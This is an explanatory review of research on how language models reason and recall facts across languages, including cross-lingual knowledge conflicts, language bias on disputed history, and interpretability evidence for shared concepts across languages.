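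When a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from China, had to use its Telugu thinking to answer school mathematics questions in Chinese, its accuracy dropped to 40%. Its accuracy in Telugu rose to 87% when it used its Chinese thinking. The quality of the thinking evidently accounted for much of the difference between the languages, but the language of the question mattered too. With the same Swahili thinking, the model got 33% right when the question was in English and 26% when it was in Swahili.

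The team also changed a number in the last sentence of the model's thinking to see whether it would repeat the mistake. A 32-billion-parameter version gave the false number as its answer 12% of the time in English and between 40% and 61% of the time in the other ten languages. It may have been better at checking or redoing the calculation in English. Newer Qwen3 models rarely repeated the false number in any language, which might mean they had seen the problems in training.

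A model can also give a correct answer with reasoning that doesn't support it. *Beg to Differ* (2025) reports that a model's written reasoning fails to support its answer more often in low-resource languages, whether or not the answer is correct. The drop in how often the reasoning supported the answer was about twice as large for languages in non-Latin scripts as for those in Latin scripts.

These studies mostly forced models to think in languages they had little practice in. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) instead trained models to do this. They made two versions of Qwen3 8B for each of five languages, one trained to think in the language of the question and the other in English. Both were trained on the same questions and answers, with about 10 billion tokens of text each. They then compared the models' average scores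 on tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming.

The models that thought in English did better by only 1.9 to 3.5 points. The overall gap between English and the other languages was larger. A model trained and tested entirely in English scored 77.0, 4.4 to 10.0 points higher than the models that worked entirely in another language. The table compares the benefit of thinking in English with the benefit of receiving the questions in English but thinking in the other language.

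| Language | Score with questions and thinking in this language | Gain from thinking in English | Gain from questions in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| German | 72.6 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

The language of the question mattered more than the language of the thinking for Swahili, which agrees with what Kang's team found, but it mattered less for the three European languages. Most of the benefit of thinking in English came from competition mathematics, where it raised scores by 12 points in Swahili and 5 to 7 points in the other languages. The training text was machine-translated, and the benefit might have been smaller with better text.

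Lasbordes's team also found signs of a shared reasoning procedure in the weights. Training changed the middle layers in similar ways in all six languages, while the changes to the first and last layers differed. When the team replaced layers 13 to 22 of the French model with those of the English one, it still reasoned in French, but its average score rose from 72.4 to 74.7, close to the 75.0 of the model that reasoned in English. This suggests that the middle layers function similarly across languages. But they can't be entirely interchangeable, because layers from the German or Chinese model brought no improvement.

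*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts at problems. It also found a smaller average advantage for thinking in English than earlier work had, though the advantage was still large for some combinations of model and language. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) found that reasoning learned in one language carries over to others better when a model is trained with reinforcement learning than when it learns by imitating worked solutions. The difference, averaged over ten test languages, was between 17.5 and 25.2 points, depending on the training language.

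### Reasoning and recall in newer models

The models trained by Lasbordes's team also show a difference between reasoning and recall. The Swahili model did as well as the French one on school mathematics, scoring 93.2% to the French model's 92.8%, but on general knowledge it scored only 62.0% to the French model's 76.5%. Hu's team would predict this pattern, but both models were close to the maximum on school mathematics, which could hide a difference in reasoning. On competition mathematics, the Swahili model was eight points behind. General knowledge questions on subjects such as law or medicine may also be harder to read in Swahili than school mathematics problems.

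Misreading the question is probably not the main problem in languages that models know better. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) classified models' errors on INCLUDE, a set of questions about regional knowledge written in local languages. In Bengali and Chinese, more than 96% of the errors came from missing or incorrect facts. This doesn't show whether the models could have produced the correct facts in another language.

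*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) gives more direct evidence about recall. The researchers kept the relevant entities out of a model's Persian training text, so any facts about them that the model could state in Persian had probably come from English. The model's transfer score was 39.9%, meaning most of its English facts did not carry over.

Strong models show much smaller differences between languages on some factual questions. *Macaron* (2026) tests knowledge of different cultures in both English and the local language. On multiple-choice questions, commercial models that reason before answering averaged 82.4% in English and 81.1% in the local language. The gap was 2.3 points for commercial models that don't reason first, and wider for weaker models. Choosing from a list is easier than recalling an answer unaided, and the training data may have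 covered many of these customs in both languages. Even so, models can avoid poor recall across languages, at least for facts they have had a good chance to learn.

### Does thinking improve recall?

Thinking may help a model recall a fact such as a singer's birthplace by bringing up related details, even though the model can't work out the answer as it would a sum. *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 938 questions about Korean culture, from history to television shows. Models answered them in Korean and in English translation, with thinking turned on and off. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

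| Model | Korean, no thinking | Korean, thinking | English, no thinking | English, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X SEED 14B | 31.6 | 34.0 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 17.2 | 16.1 | 14.9 | 15.3 |

Thinking helped two of the three models more in their weaker language. HyperCLOVA, a Korean model, gained 6.8 points in English and 2.4 in Korean, while Qwen3 gained 2.0 points in Korean and 0.4 in English. Ko's team conclude that thinking helps a model express knowledge it already has but can't produce in that language. EXAONE, also a Korean model, did slightly worse in Korean with thinking, so the effect isn't reliable. Qwen3's improvement in Korean was only about 19 questions.

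HyperCLOVA's large gain in English came instead from answering more questions. Without thinking, it declined to answer 44.9% of the English questions, compared with 0.6% with thinking. Among the questions it attempted, it was right 15.4% of the time in both cases, so thinking did not make its answers more accurate. It must have been able to produce some of the facts it had seemed to lack, but had tended to decline to answer.

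Much of the gap between scripts also remains when models think before answering. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) tested many such models on questions from ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo. Accuracy was 13% lower when the question was in a different script from that of the fact's source language.

The language a model thinks in may matter more than whether it thinks at all. Diskind and colleagues found that thinking in the language of the question raised accuracy by 6 points on ECLeKTic and by 7 on a set of more widely known facts. When the model first reasoned about where the fact came from and then chose a language to think in, the gains were 15 and 16 points, with about the same amount of computation.

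## When sources in different languages disagree

Many AI systems search for documents and pass them to a model along with the question. The documents may be in several languages and may contradict one another or what the model learned in training. Zhao and colleagues based their claim of a "structurally fragmented" latent space on CLEAR, their test of such conflicts.

The study used 898 questions from PopQA, which asks for single facts about entities, and 1,000 from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that Hu's team also used. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated both sets, and people checked the translations. Seven of the ten languages use the Latin alphabet (English, German, French, Afrikaans, Icelandic, Turkish and Swahili), and three don't (Chinese, Japanese and Bengali). The six models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya Expanse 8B and two sizes of Qwen3.

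The test has four tasks. In the first, the model answers each question three times without documents, and its most common answer counts as its parametric knowledge. In the second, it receives a document in the question's language that contradicts this answer. In the third, the contradicting document is in a different language from the question. In the fourth, the model receives two documents in different languages, one true and one false, and the question is in one of those languages.

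Zhao's team measured how often a model keeps a correct answer and how often it gives up a wrong one:

stubborn rate = P(correct answer | correct without documents, false document supplied)

persuasion rate = P(correct answer | wrong without documents, true document supplied)

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right without documents. If it keeps the right answer to six of those 40 after reading false documents, its stubborn rate is 15%. If it corrects 48 of the other 60 after reading true documents, its persuasion rate is 80%.

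When the documents were in the language of the question, the models' stubborn rate averaged 13% on PopQA and 28% on StrategyQA, and the persuasion rates were 81% and 85%. Zhao's team infer that models are less likely to abandon conclusions reached by reasoning than simple facts. But a model that guessed at random would keep half its correct answers on yes-or-no questions and almost none on PopQA, so a stubborn rate of 28% on StrategyQA doesn't show much resistance.

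### From persuasion rates to a script barrier

The argument for a fragmented space starts from the difference between each language's persuasion rates on PopQA and StrategyQA. Zhao's team report that Chinese, Japanese and Bengali had much lower rates on PopQA, while Icelandic and Swahili had similar rates on both or higher ones on PopQA.

They explain this with two mechanisms. In reasoning, a document's influence on the model depends on how much training text its language has, so Chinese documents are good at correcting mistakes. For facts about entities, it depends on how closely the document's language resembles the form in which the model stores names. They suggest that models store names in a space centred on the Latin alphabet. Swahili documents would then match the stored names easily, while Chinese ones would face what they call a "script barrier". They conclude that the latent space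 is fragmented, because models reason fluently in every script but ground their facts less reliably in some.

The last step is a large inference, because Zhao's team didn't measure any hidden states. They also turned off thinking to capture the models' immediate reactions, so the results may not apply to models that think before answering. More fundamentally, the persuasion rates don't clearly show the pattern the argument depends on. The table gives the rates averaged over the six models when the document was in the language of the question.

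| Language | PopQA persuasion rate | StrategyQA persuasion rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 83.2% | 85.7% | −2.5 |
| Chinese | 83.0% | 85.7% | −2.7 |
| Icelandic | 79.3% | 82.5% | −3.2 |
| Swahili | 77.7% | 81.1% | −3.4 |
| English | 81.3% | 86.3% | −5.0 |
| Japanese | 82.4% | 87.6% | −5.2 |
| Turkish | 81.5% | 86.8% | −5.3 |
| German | 81.0% | 86.8% | −5.8 |
| French | 80.5% | 86.5% | −6.0 |
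| Bengali | 78.5% | 85.5% | −7.0 |

The differences don't divide the languages by script. German and French have larger differences than Chinese and Japanese, and Swahili has the lowest persuasion rate of all the languages on PopQA, where it should do well if the argument is right.

Zhao's team cite Aya Expanse as a clear case of the inversion. Its persuasion rate in Swahili was 3.8 points higher on PopQA than on StrategyQA, while in Chinese it was 7.8 points lower. But Chinese documents still corrected more of its PopQA errors than Swahili ones did, 85.5% against 70.3%. The inversion appears because Swahili documents corrected an even smaller share of its StrategyQA errors, 66.5%, which is not far above what guessing would. The pattern also varies across models, as GPT-4o-mini and the larger Qwen3 had higher persuasion rates in Chinese on PopQA than on StrategyQA.

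Zhao's team don't say whether their own comparison used the second task or the third. If it used the third, with documents in a different language from the question, the pattern may differ from the one in the table. The table is also an imperfect comparison, because the persuasion rate covers only the questions that a model first got wrong. On average, models got 72% of PopQA wrong in Chinese and 53% in English, so the Chinese rate probably includes more easy questions.

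The claim about reasoning has similar problems. Zhao's team call the relationship between a language's persuasiveness and its amount of training text "almost strictly linear", but eight of the ten languages have StrategyQA persuasion rates within about two points of each other. Turkish, which they class as lower-resource, ties with German. They also call Bengali lower-resource in one passage and high-resource in the next, where it is one of the three languages that support their argument.

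### Closed-book answers

If facts were more fragmented than reasoning, models should lose more of their English accuracy on PopQA than on StrategyQA when the question is in another language. The raw scores seem to show this. GPT-4o-mini scored 52.7% on PopQA in English and 27.6% in Chinese, but 74.1% and 70.0% on StrategyQA. The StrategyQA scores have to be corrected for guessing, though, since a model that knows nothing will get about 50%:

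share of English score kept = (score in Chinese − 50) / (score in English − 50)

For GPT-4o-mini this is 20.0/24.1, or 83%. On PopQA, where guessing rarely works, it is simply 27.6/52.7, or 52%.

| Model | Share of English score kept in Chinese, PopQA | Share kept in Chinese, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen3 80B | 64% | 67% |
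| Qwen3 8B | 73% | 48% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 62% | 31% |

Two models kept more of their English score on StrategyQA, two kept more on PopQA, and two kept about the same share on both. The figures for the smaller models are very uncertain. If Aya Expanse's StrategyQA score in Chinese were three points higher, its share would be 55%, and if it were three points lower, 8%. Even so, there is no sign that factual recall consistently suffers more than reasoning. Hu's experiment showed that StrategyQA without documents doesn't test reasoning alone.

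The PopQA scores give some support to the idea that script matters. The models averaged 31% in Swahili and 28% in Chinese, although Chinese has far more training text. Qwen3 8B and Aya Expanse did better in Chinese, but the other four did better in Swahili, three of them by at least seven points. GPT-4o-mini scored 40.5% in Swahili, 13 points more than in Chinese. As with ECLeKTic, the higher Swahili scores could be because many names are spelled the same in English and Swahili.

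Grading could also account for small differences between languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, including its own, and accepted spellings that an exact comparison would reject. This added 7.3 points to the average score in Swahili and 5.3 in Chinese.

### Choosing between two documents

The fourth task gives better evidence about persuasion across languages, because the true and false documents compete directly. Zhao's team tested each pair of languages by asking the question first in the language of the true document and then in the language of the false one.

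On StrategyQA, models tended to follow true documents in English, Chinese and Japanese even when the question was in the language of the false document. On PopQA, Chinese and Japanese documents often lost this advantage. A script barrier could explain the difference, but the two tasks also require different kinds of answer. To answer a German PopQA question from a Chinese document, the model has to write a Chinese name in Latin letters, while for StrategyQA it only has to answer true or false. The difficulty might therefore lie in converting names, which researchers can examine more directly with tests that vary only the script.

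Zhao's team also grouped the questions by whether the model, when given no documents, had answered correctly in each of the two languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six models. "True" and "false" in the headings indicate which document was in the same language as the question.

| Languages in which the model already knew the answer | PopQA, true | PopQA, false | StrategyQA, true | StrategyQA, false |
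|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 73 | 39 | 79 | 56 |
| Only that of the true document | 72 | 28 | 70 | 36 |
| Only that of the false document | 64 | 31 | 63 | 39 |
| Neither | 59 | 17 | 52 | 24 |

The paper's caption defines the groups by whether the documents are true, but the text defines them by what the model knew. The numbers make sense only under the text's definition.

Switching the question to the language of the false document lowered accuracy on PopQA from 73% to 39%. Missing facts can't explain this drop, because the model had answered correctly in both languages before it saw any documents.

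Prior knowledge seems to help more when it is in the language of the question. When the question was in the language of the true document, accuracy on PopQA was 72% if the model had prior knowledge of the answer only in that language, and 64% if it had it only in the other. This fits the fragmented view, but it would also happen if the model stored each fact once but recalled it more reliably in one of the languages.

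### Missing facts and conflicting facts in Wikipedia

Query-language preference is the tendency to follow documents in the language of the question. Ki and colleagues tested it with WALDO, a set of 11,888 questions based on Wikipedia articles in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali. Each question is about a fact added to one of these articles since 2020 and missing from the English article on the same subject.

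The model receives both articles and a question, written either in English or in the language of the non-English article. In the first version of the test, the English article lacks the fact. In the second, the researchers used a language model to insert a false version of the fact into the English article. For example, the Japanese article on the cartoon character Cinnamoroll gives March 3, 2023 as the launch date of its official YouTube channel, while the altered English article gives April 7.

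Ki's team wanted the models to answer from the articles rather than from memory. So for each of the eight models, they kept only questions that were about events after the reported end of its training data and that it got wrong in both languages without the articles. This left 968 questions for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the most recent model in the test. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 gave the answer from the non-English article.

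| Non-English article | Fact missing from English article: question in article's language | Fact missing: question in English | Articles conflict: question in article's language | Articles conflict: question in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 100.0% | 96.2% | 81.5% | 20.4% |
| Chinese | 99.3% | 99.3% | 87.5% | 23.9% |
| Japanese | 98.7% | 97.4% | 97.0% | 25.0% |
| Korean | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.0% | 17.0% |
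| Bengali | 95.6% | 99.3% | 88.5% | 19.8% |

When only the Korean article contained the fact, GPT-5.5 found it every time, whichever language the question was in. When the English article contradicted the Korean one, its answer depended mostly on the language of the question. The other commercial models behaved similarly. The three small open models used the non-English article 12 to 18 points less often for English questions even when the English article lacked the fact, so they may have had trouble finding information across languages.

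When the articles conflicted, all eight models strongly preferred the one in the language of the question. On average, they gave the non-English article's answer 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that article's language. The gap was about 44 points for French and between 55 and 65 for the other four languages. French shares its script with English, so a difference in script may strengthen the preference, but French also shares much more vocabulary with English than the other languages do. Script can't be the only cause, because the gap for French is still large.

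Ki's team ruled out some other explanations. To check whether the inserted facts looked less believable, they swapped the two versions, putting the original fact in the English article and the false one in the other. The preference remained about as strong. GPT-5.5 gave the English article's answer to 76.5% of English questions and 20.4% of non-English ones. When both articles stated the same fact, GPT-5.5's accuracy in the two languages differed by less than half a point. Adding four more documents from a web search did not change the overall pattern, though the team tested this on only 100 questions.

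It isn't clear why the models have this preference. Ki's team tested several possible causes on the three small open models, including the length and order of the articles and whether the question concerned the local culture. None reliably predicted the preference.

Ki's team excluded the questions that a model could already answer, so the preference in WALDO doesn't come from different facts in the model's weights. The same preference could therefore account for much of the effect of language in CLEAR's fourth task, even if models don't store facts separately for each language.

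### Choosing without mentioning the conflict

Ki's team asked for a single sentence and a citation of the most relevant article, which gave the models little room to mention a disagreement. Östling and Kurfalı (2026) found in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* that models rarely mention one even when the prompt leaves more room. The researchers inserted contradictory sentences in two languages into collections of news articles. For example, one sentence names John Delcroft as the original singer of the invented band Cinderfax, while another names John Ashwren.

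GPT-5.2 gave both names in none of 2,400 attempts when given about 1,000 words of news, and in 13 of 2,400 when given about 25,000 words. The prompt asked for only a full name, but models still missed most of the contradictions in a smaller test without this instruction. Models can do better when told to look for contradictions, so the results depend partly on what the user asks for.

The twelve models tended to favour sentences in the language of the prompt, but they also had some preferences regardless of the prompt's language. Most ignored information in Russian more often than chance would predict, and six favoured Chinese. A general barrier between Latin and other scripts should have put both languages at a disadvantage. However, this is an imperfect test of script, because the Chinese sentence in Östling and Kurfalı's example keeps the names in Latin letters.

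Preferring sources in the language of the question can be useful. *MLAIRE* (2026), a method for evaluating multilingual search, treats this preference as part of serving the user, who may not be able to check a source in another language. When the researchers replaced an English passage with one of the same meaning in the user's language, models answered better and were more likely to reply in that language. The preference becomes a problem when it outweighs the quality of the evidence, and *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) reports that models will cite a less relevant document because of its language.

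### Disagreement in the training data

Training texts in different languages can also disagree. For example, Russians often credit Alexander Popov with inventing the radio, while people elsewhere usually credit Guglielmo Marconi. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models in twelve languages about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries.

The models named Popov in 85% of their answers in Russian and about 48% in other languages. They named Bi Sheng, who worked on movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, 19 percentage points more often when the question was in Chinese, and the aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont 15 points more often in Portuguese. More famous figures such as Marconi and Alexander Graham Bell appeared in 98% to 100% of answers in every language.

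Guey and colleagues estimated that using the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of naming that person by 80%, after accounting for factors such as answer length and the claimant's prominence. The effect was stronger for claimants whose countries commemorate them more, for example with holidays or statues.

These differences are mostly in emphasis. Only 4.6% of answers named one inventor without mentioning a rival or a dispute. The models evidently had access to Popov's claim in languages other than Russian, since they mentioned him in about half of their non-Russian answers. The language of the question changed how likely they were to mention him.

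*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) finds a similar contrast between settled and disputed history. The most common answers in each language agreed almost perfectly on Ottoman rule and the Holocaust in Romania. Answers in Hungarian often departed from the consensus on the demography of Transylvania, which has a large Hungarian minority, and answers in Russian often departed from it on the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu.

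Governments can create such differences by controlling the media, because political institutions shape the text that exists in a language and models learn from that text. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues studied this in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in Nature and presented in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026). In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team say their study partly explains why the same political question can get very different answers in two languages.

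*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes, for example, that Chinese government positions appear in widely used training data and affect what models say. This effect is separate from the government's regulation of Chinese AI companies and can extend to American models.

Solomon Messing, a co-author of the Nature study, writes that the team tested the models in 2023 and 2024. The team later gave newer models the first half of phrases from state-coordinated media, and these models completed the phrases much more often than the models in the original study had. This shows that the newer models have memorised more of this text, but not that their political answers differ more between languages.

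The effect of a language can be hard to separate from that of the company that built the model. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* finds that Chinese models answering in Chinese rate some political figures very differently from American models answering in English. Both the language and the model differ in this comparison, so either could explain the gap. Guey's team avoided this problem by asking each model the same questions in every language.

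A model's answers can also diverge when only its source documents change. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories and found that answers in different languages disagreed more when the models drew on state media aimed at foreign audiences. The paper also cites earlier work in which models gave the most consistent answers when they could search Wikipedia in several languages.

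### How shared facts can give conflicting answers

Even if a model's languages fully shared one representation space, it could give conflicting answers. Suppose it represents the question "Who invented the radio?" identically in Russian and English, and stores the claims for Popov and Marconi only once each. It would still learn to answer differently in the two languages, because it is trained to predict how texts continue, and Russian texts tend to credit Popov while English texts tend to credit Marconi.

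Suppose 80% of Russian texts and 10% of English texts credit Popov with inventing radio, and the rest credit Marconi. A model that takes the language into account can match both figures. One that ignores it, and sees equal amounts of Russian and English, can do no better than predict "Popov" 45% of the time in both. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error in training, would average 0.41 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Training would therefore favour the model that answers differently in each language.

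This doesn't require a second copy of either claim. The model could combine what it stores about the claims with an adjustment for the language:

log-odds of "Popov" = shared score + language adjustment

The odds of "Popov" are 1 to 9 in English and 4 to 1 in Russian. If English is the baseline, the adjustment for Russian multiplies the odds by 36. The model has the information needed for this adjustment because it must keep track of which language to answer in.

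Similarly, a model reading documents could understand both dates for Cinnamoroll's channel equally well and use the language of the question to choose between them. This fits GPT-5.5's results, since the model could find facts in either article when the two didn't conflict.

When testing for shared facts, it would help to ask the model what each side claims, as well as which claim is right. If a model could explain the case for Popov in English but still named Marconi as the inventor of radio, it would have access to both accounts. If it could explain the case for Popov only in Russian, that would be better evidence that it stores the facts separately for each language.

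But conflicting sources can't explain every inconsistency between languages. Hebrew texts are unlikely to contain a different founding date for Kreeda Bharti, so the model's wrong answers in Hebrew must have another cause.

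## Evidence that languages share concepts inside a model

Zhao's team inferred a fragmented latent space but did not measure any hidden states. Researchers who have measured them mostly find that languages share representations, at least for simple concepts.

### English words in the middle layers

To choose its next token, a model multiplies its last hidden state by a table of numbers with one row per token, which gives every token a score. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which token would score highest if the model stopped there.

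In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the lens on Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then gives "fleur", so the next token should be the Chinese word for flower. The team used words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English so they could read off each word's probability.

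In the first 40 layers of the 80-layer model, the lens gave almost the same probability to all 32,000 tokens. From layer 41 to layer 70 it favoured "flower", even though the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became more probable than "flower" only in the last ten layers.

Wendler's team suggest that the middle layers hold a concept that isn't a word in any language but lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one. On this view, the model only appears to translate into English, reason, and then translate back.

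To see how this could work, suppose a hidden state has three numbers. The first represents the concept of a flower, the second represents language (positive for English, negative for Chinese), and the third holds other information. The row for "flower" is (1, 0.5, 0) and the row for the Chinese word is (0.6, −0.5, 0). Multiplying each row by the hidden state, number by number, and adding the results gives that word's score.

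| Hidden state | Score of "flower" | Score of the Chinese word |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: (2, 0, 5) | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Last layer: (2, −3, 0) | 0.5 | 2.7 |

In the middle layer, the lens gives "flower" a higher score even though the number for language is zero, because the English word has a stronger link to the concept. The third number is the largest, but it has no effect on the lens's output. Much of the real model's hidden state also pointed in directions that had little effect on the scores.

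Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that models make important decisions in a space close to English. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Chinese, then used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In the Chinese sentences, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but grammatical words rarely did in the two less English-centred models.

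Schut's team also used steering vectors, fixed directions added to hidden states to change what a model writes. For example, subtracting the hidden state for "hate" from the one for "love" gives a vector that makes text more loving. Vectors made from English text were generally better at getting a model to write about a topic in another language than vectors made from text in that language. The team conclude that the space isn't universal, but the English vectors might be more precise because the models had seen far more English.

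*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model turns inputs with the same meaning into similar hidden states, processes those states, and then converts the result into the form it needs. The name comes from a theory that one region of the brain combines information from the different senses. The hypothesis covers code, arithmetic, images and sound as well as languages.

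Wu's team found that the middle layers of Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, were closer to Chinese words even when it was reading English, the reverse of Llama's pattern. In BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, no language dominated the middle layers, and the lens mostly returned symbols with no clear meaning. Yet in both of these models and in two versions of Llama, the hidden states of English sentences and their Chinese translations were more similar than those of unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers.

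A shared space therefore doesn't have to be close to English, and the lens may not produce readable words from it. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found the same shared structure in the models trained without English.

Wu's team also found that a steering vector made from the English words "Good" and "Bad" changed the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text about as well as one made from the equivalent words in those languages. Schut found instead that English vectors work best, but in both studies a vector made from English could have the intended effect on text in another language.

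### Swapping the concept and the language

Activation patching tests more directly what a hidden state contributes to an answer. Researchers run a model on a source prompt and save one of its hidden states. They then run the model on a target prompt, replace the original hidden state with the saved one, and see whether the output changes.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) copied hidden states from a source prompt into a target prompt in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. In their example, the source prompt asks the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt asks it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They first replaced the hidden state of the target prompt's last token, one layer at a time.

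| Layer replaced | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

Replacing a layer between 12 and 16 changed the language of the answer but not the concept. By that point in the source run, the last token already encoded Italian as the answer's language but did not yet encode the concept of a book. The model evidently determines the language and the concept in separate steps.

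The team then made the opposite swap. They replaced the hidden states of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer through the last. If they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", so the swap had changed the concept but not the language.

These results fit two explanations. The model might represent the concept of a book separately from any language. Or it might represent "book in German" as one inseparable thing and have a different translation procedure for each pair of languages. In that case, it could have used its German-to-Chinese procedure in the second experiment.

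To decide between them, Dumas's team averaged the hidden states for "book" from five prompts, in which the word was in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian. If each hidden state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average is:

average hidden state = concept part + average of the five language parts

Averaging leaves the concept part unchanged. The probability of the correct Chinese word went up with the average. If the concept and the language were inseparable, the model should have done worse, because the average would be a mixture that no translation procedure was suited to. Averaging several prompts that used the same pair of languages did not raise the probability, so the improvement didn't come just from smoothing out differences between prompts. The result held for other models, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

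One of the five words was Chinese, which may have made the Chinese answer easier to produce. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, the team inserted averaged hidden states into prompts that ask for a definition. When the averages came from Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish, the model defined the concepts in French about as well as when it received the French words.

The averaging experiment is good evidence against a separate concept of "book" for each language. The hidden states may still contain information about language, but the experiment shows that this information doesn't stop the model from using the concept.

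### One question in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar separation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They used a second model that imitates parts of Haiku but is easier to interpret. This second model has 30 million units called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable word or idea.

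The team asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, and language-specific features then helped produce the right word. Of 27 features in the groups the team identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. But only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three, so the processes were less alike than the count of 20 suggests.

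The researchers then changed features inside Claude while it was giving the opposite of "small" in each language. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in each language. When they replaced the features for smallness with those for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot". Replacing the features for the prompt's language changed only the language of the answer. The synonym swap worked only when the new features were about four times as strong as normal, so the conditions were quite unnatural for Claude.

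To see whether this was typical, Lindsey's team recorded which features were active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Translations overlapped most in the middle layers. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. The increase was especially large between Chinese and the two languages written in the Latin alphabet, so any barrier between scripts seems to shrink as models improve.

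The index also rises with the length of the text, so it may partly count features unrelated to meaning. To check this, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with those of their French translations. The last sentences shared more features than the first, whereas for unrelated paragraphs the first sentences shared more. This suggests that the overlap does reflect meaning, which the model represents more fully as it processes more of the text, although they present the result as preliminary.

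English still had a special role in Claude. The features for largeness were often more strongly connected to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. Lindsey's team conclude that Claude uses multilingual concepts but outputs English by default, which is close to Wendler's explanation. However, they chose examples where their method worked, and they found its account satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

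Anthropic infers that Claude can learn something in one language and use it in another. This transfer often works, but not reliably. On ECLeKTic, even the much newer Claude Opus 4.7 was less accurate in the target languages than in the source language.

### Similar spaces without shared weights

Two studies from August 2026 make similarity between hidden states harder to interpret.

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared small models that were each trained on about a gigabyte of text in a single language. Each model had 125 million parameters. English made up at most about 0.1% of the non-English training text in the nine languages used for the main tests.

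The numbers in one model's hidden states don't correspond directly to those in another's, so Zhou's team used translated sentences to find a rotation that aligned the two models' hidden states. A rotation turns all the hidden states together, keeping the angles and distances between them the same. The team then took new sentences in one language, rotated their hidden states, and looked for the closest match in the other model. This found the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation.

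They also used the rotation for patching. For example, they could take the English model's hidden states for "France" in a sentence about its capital and insert them into the German model in place of those for another country. These patches raised the probability of the inserted country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for random numbers with similar statistics. Hidden states from the German model itself did so in 98% of cases. For French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, the rotated English hidden states succeeded in at least 66% of cases.

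Zhou's team count any increase in the probability of the new capital as a success, even if the old one is still the most likely answer, though they describe this as flipping the model's prediction. They also chose the starting layer that gave the best results for each language, but with a fixed layer the figure for German was still 80%. The method worked less well for facts about who wrote a book or other work. It succeeded in 47% of those cases, compared with 17% for random numbers and 55% for the German model's own hidden states.

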